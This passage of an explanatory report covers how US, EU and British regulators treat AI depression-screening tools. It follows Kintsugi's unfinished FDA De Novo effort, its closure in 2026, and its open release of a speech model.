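In the United States, the evidence a developer needs depends mainly on the tool's intended use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices, for the committee's November 2025 meeting, as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Gupta explains that new diagnostic devices may have to go through De Novo review, the route for devices with no existing equivalent. The FDA can then require clinical testing before release and a plan for monitoring performance afterwards. The testing has to match the intended use and include an appropriate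 way of establishing who is ill. Gupta's slides set no minimum accuracy.

Products sold for general wellness can avoid this review, so a voice app that claims only to track "wellbeing" may reach the public with much less evidence. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app company's website, reports no new FDA guidance on digital mental health between the committee's meeting and 29 September 2026.

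The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires an independent body to review software that informs diagnosis before it goes on sale. Manufacturers need clinical evidence for the software's intended purpose and must keep collecting it after release. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for such devices, but the EU has since been revising how and when these apply.

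Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, but added stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents in June 2025. Its older classification rules let manufacturers self-certify some software that would need outside review in the EU. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, publishes separate evidence standards for digital products. Neither the EU nor Britain sets a minimum sensitivity for depression screening.

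### Kintsugi's attempt to get FDA authorisation

Kintsugi met the FDA four times between 2022 and 2025 to prepare a De Novo application. According to Kintsugi's slides for the committee, the topics included the reference standard, the design of the main trial, the minimum accuracy and, in 2025, further studies of clinical usefulness and of how people would use the device. Each meeting lasted an hour, and Chang said waits of a hundred days or more between rounds were very hard on a startup.

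She was one of 16 speakers at a public hearing before the committee on 6 November 2025, where she argued that regulators shouldn't hold back a useful tool because it is imperfect. The committee did not review the tool's data, so her appearance was not a regulatory test of its accuracy.

Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory. In *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026), a report for The Verge, Chang says the company spent much of its time teaching the FDA about AI. Government shutdowns caused further delays. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, estimates that Kintsugi spent $16 million on the process. Chang said the company needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish, according to Nico in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about startups.

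Kintsugi never obtained FDA authorisation and very probably never filed its De Novo application. The FDA's summary of the November meeting describes the submission as "upcoming", so Kintsugi had not filed by then. Innolitics wrote three days after the closure announcement that the company never got to file, and Hart reports that the money ran out while it was waiting for its final submission. The FDA doesn't publish pending applications, so Kintsugi could have filed in the last three months. Kintsugi's slides describe the main trial as part of "its FDA De Novo submission", and its closure statement refers to navigating the path of "FDA De Novo Clearance", which could suggest that it had been successful. But Kintsugi conceded in the same statement that it may not have reached "the finish line".

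Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice, argues that the FDA should ask for less evidence before release and more afterwards, partly because only real use shows how well a model performs as patients and clinics change. That reason is sound, but Innolitics also acknowledges the main objection, that companies have little reason to pay for studies once they can sell the product. For depression screening, ordinary use would also produce mostly questionnaire results, so developers would still need to compare the model's results with diagnostic interviews, and it is safer to do this before release.

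Kintsugi instead made its newer model public, so anyone can now use it without the company's supervision. Hart suggests that employers or insurers could use it to screen people. Chang thinks underuse is the more realistic risk, because the organisations with the most to gain from misusing the model face the highest barriers to deploying it. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed training and testing records that regulators expect. He thinks companies are more likely to use the model as a starting point and add their own data and validation.

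The model card calls the model "clinical-grade" and lists clinical decision support among its uses, but it also warns about speech recorded outside controlled environments, where most screening at home or by phone would take place. A clinic that wants to use the model would have to test it on its own patients' recordings, choose its own thresholds and pay for its own diagnostic interviews. Kintsugi's main trial is unlikely to replace that work, because the company will not share participants' individual data, according to the registry entry copied by Syfrah (2025), a clinical-trials website.
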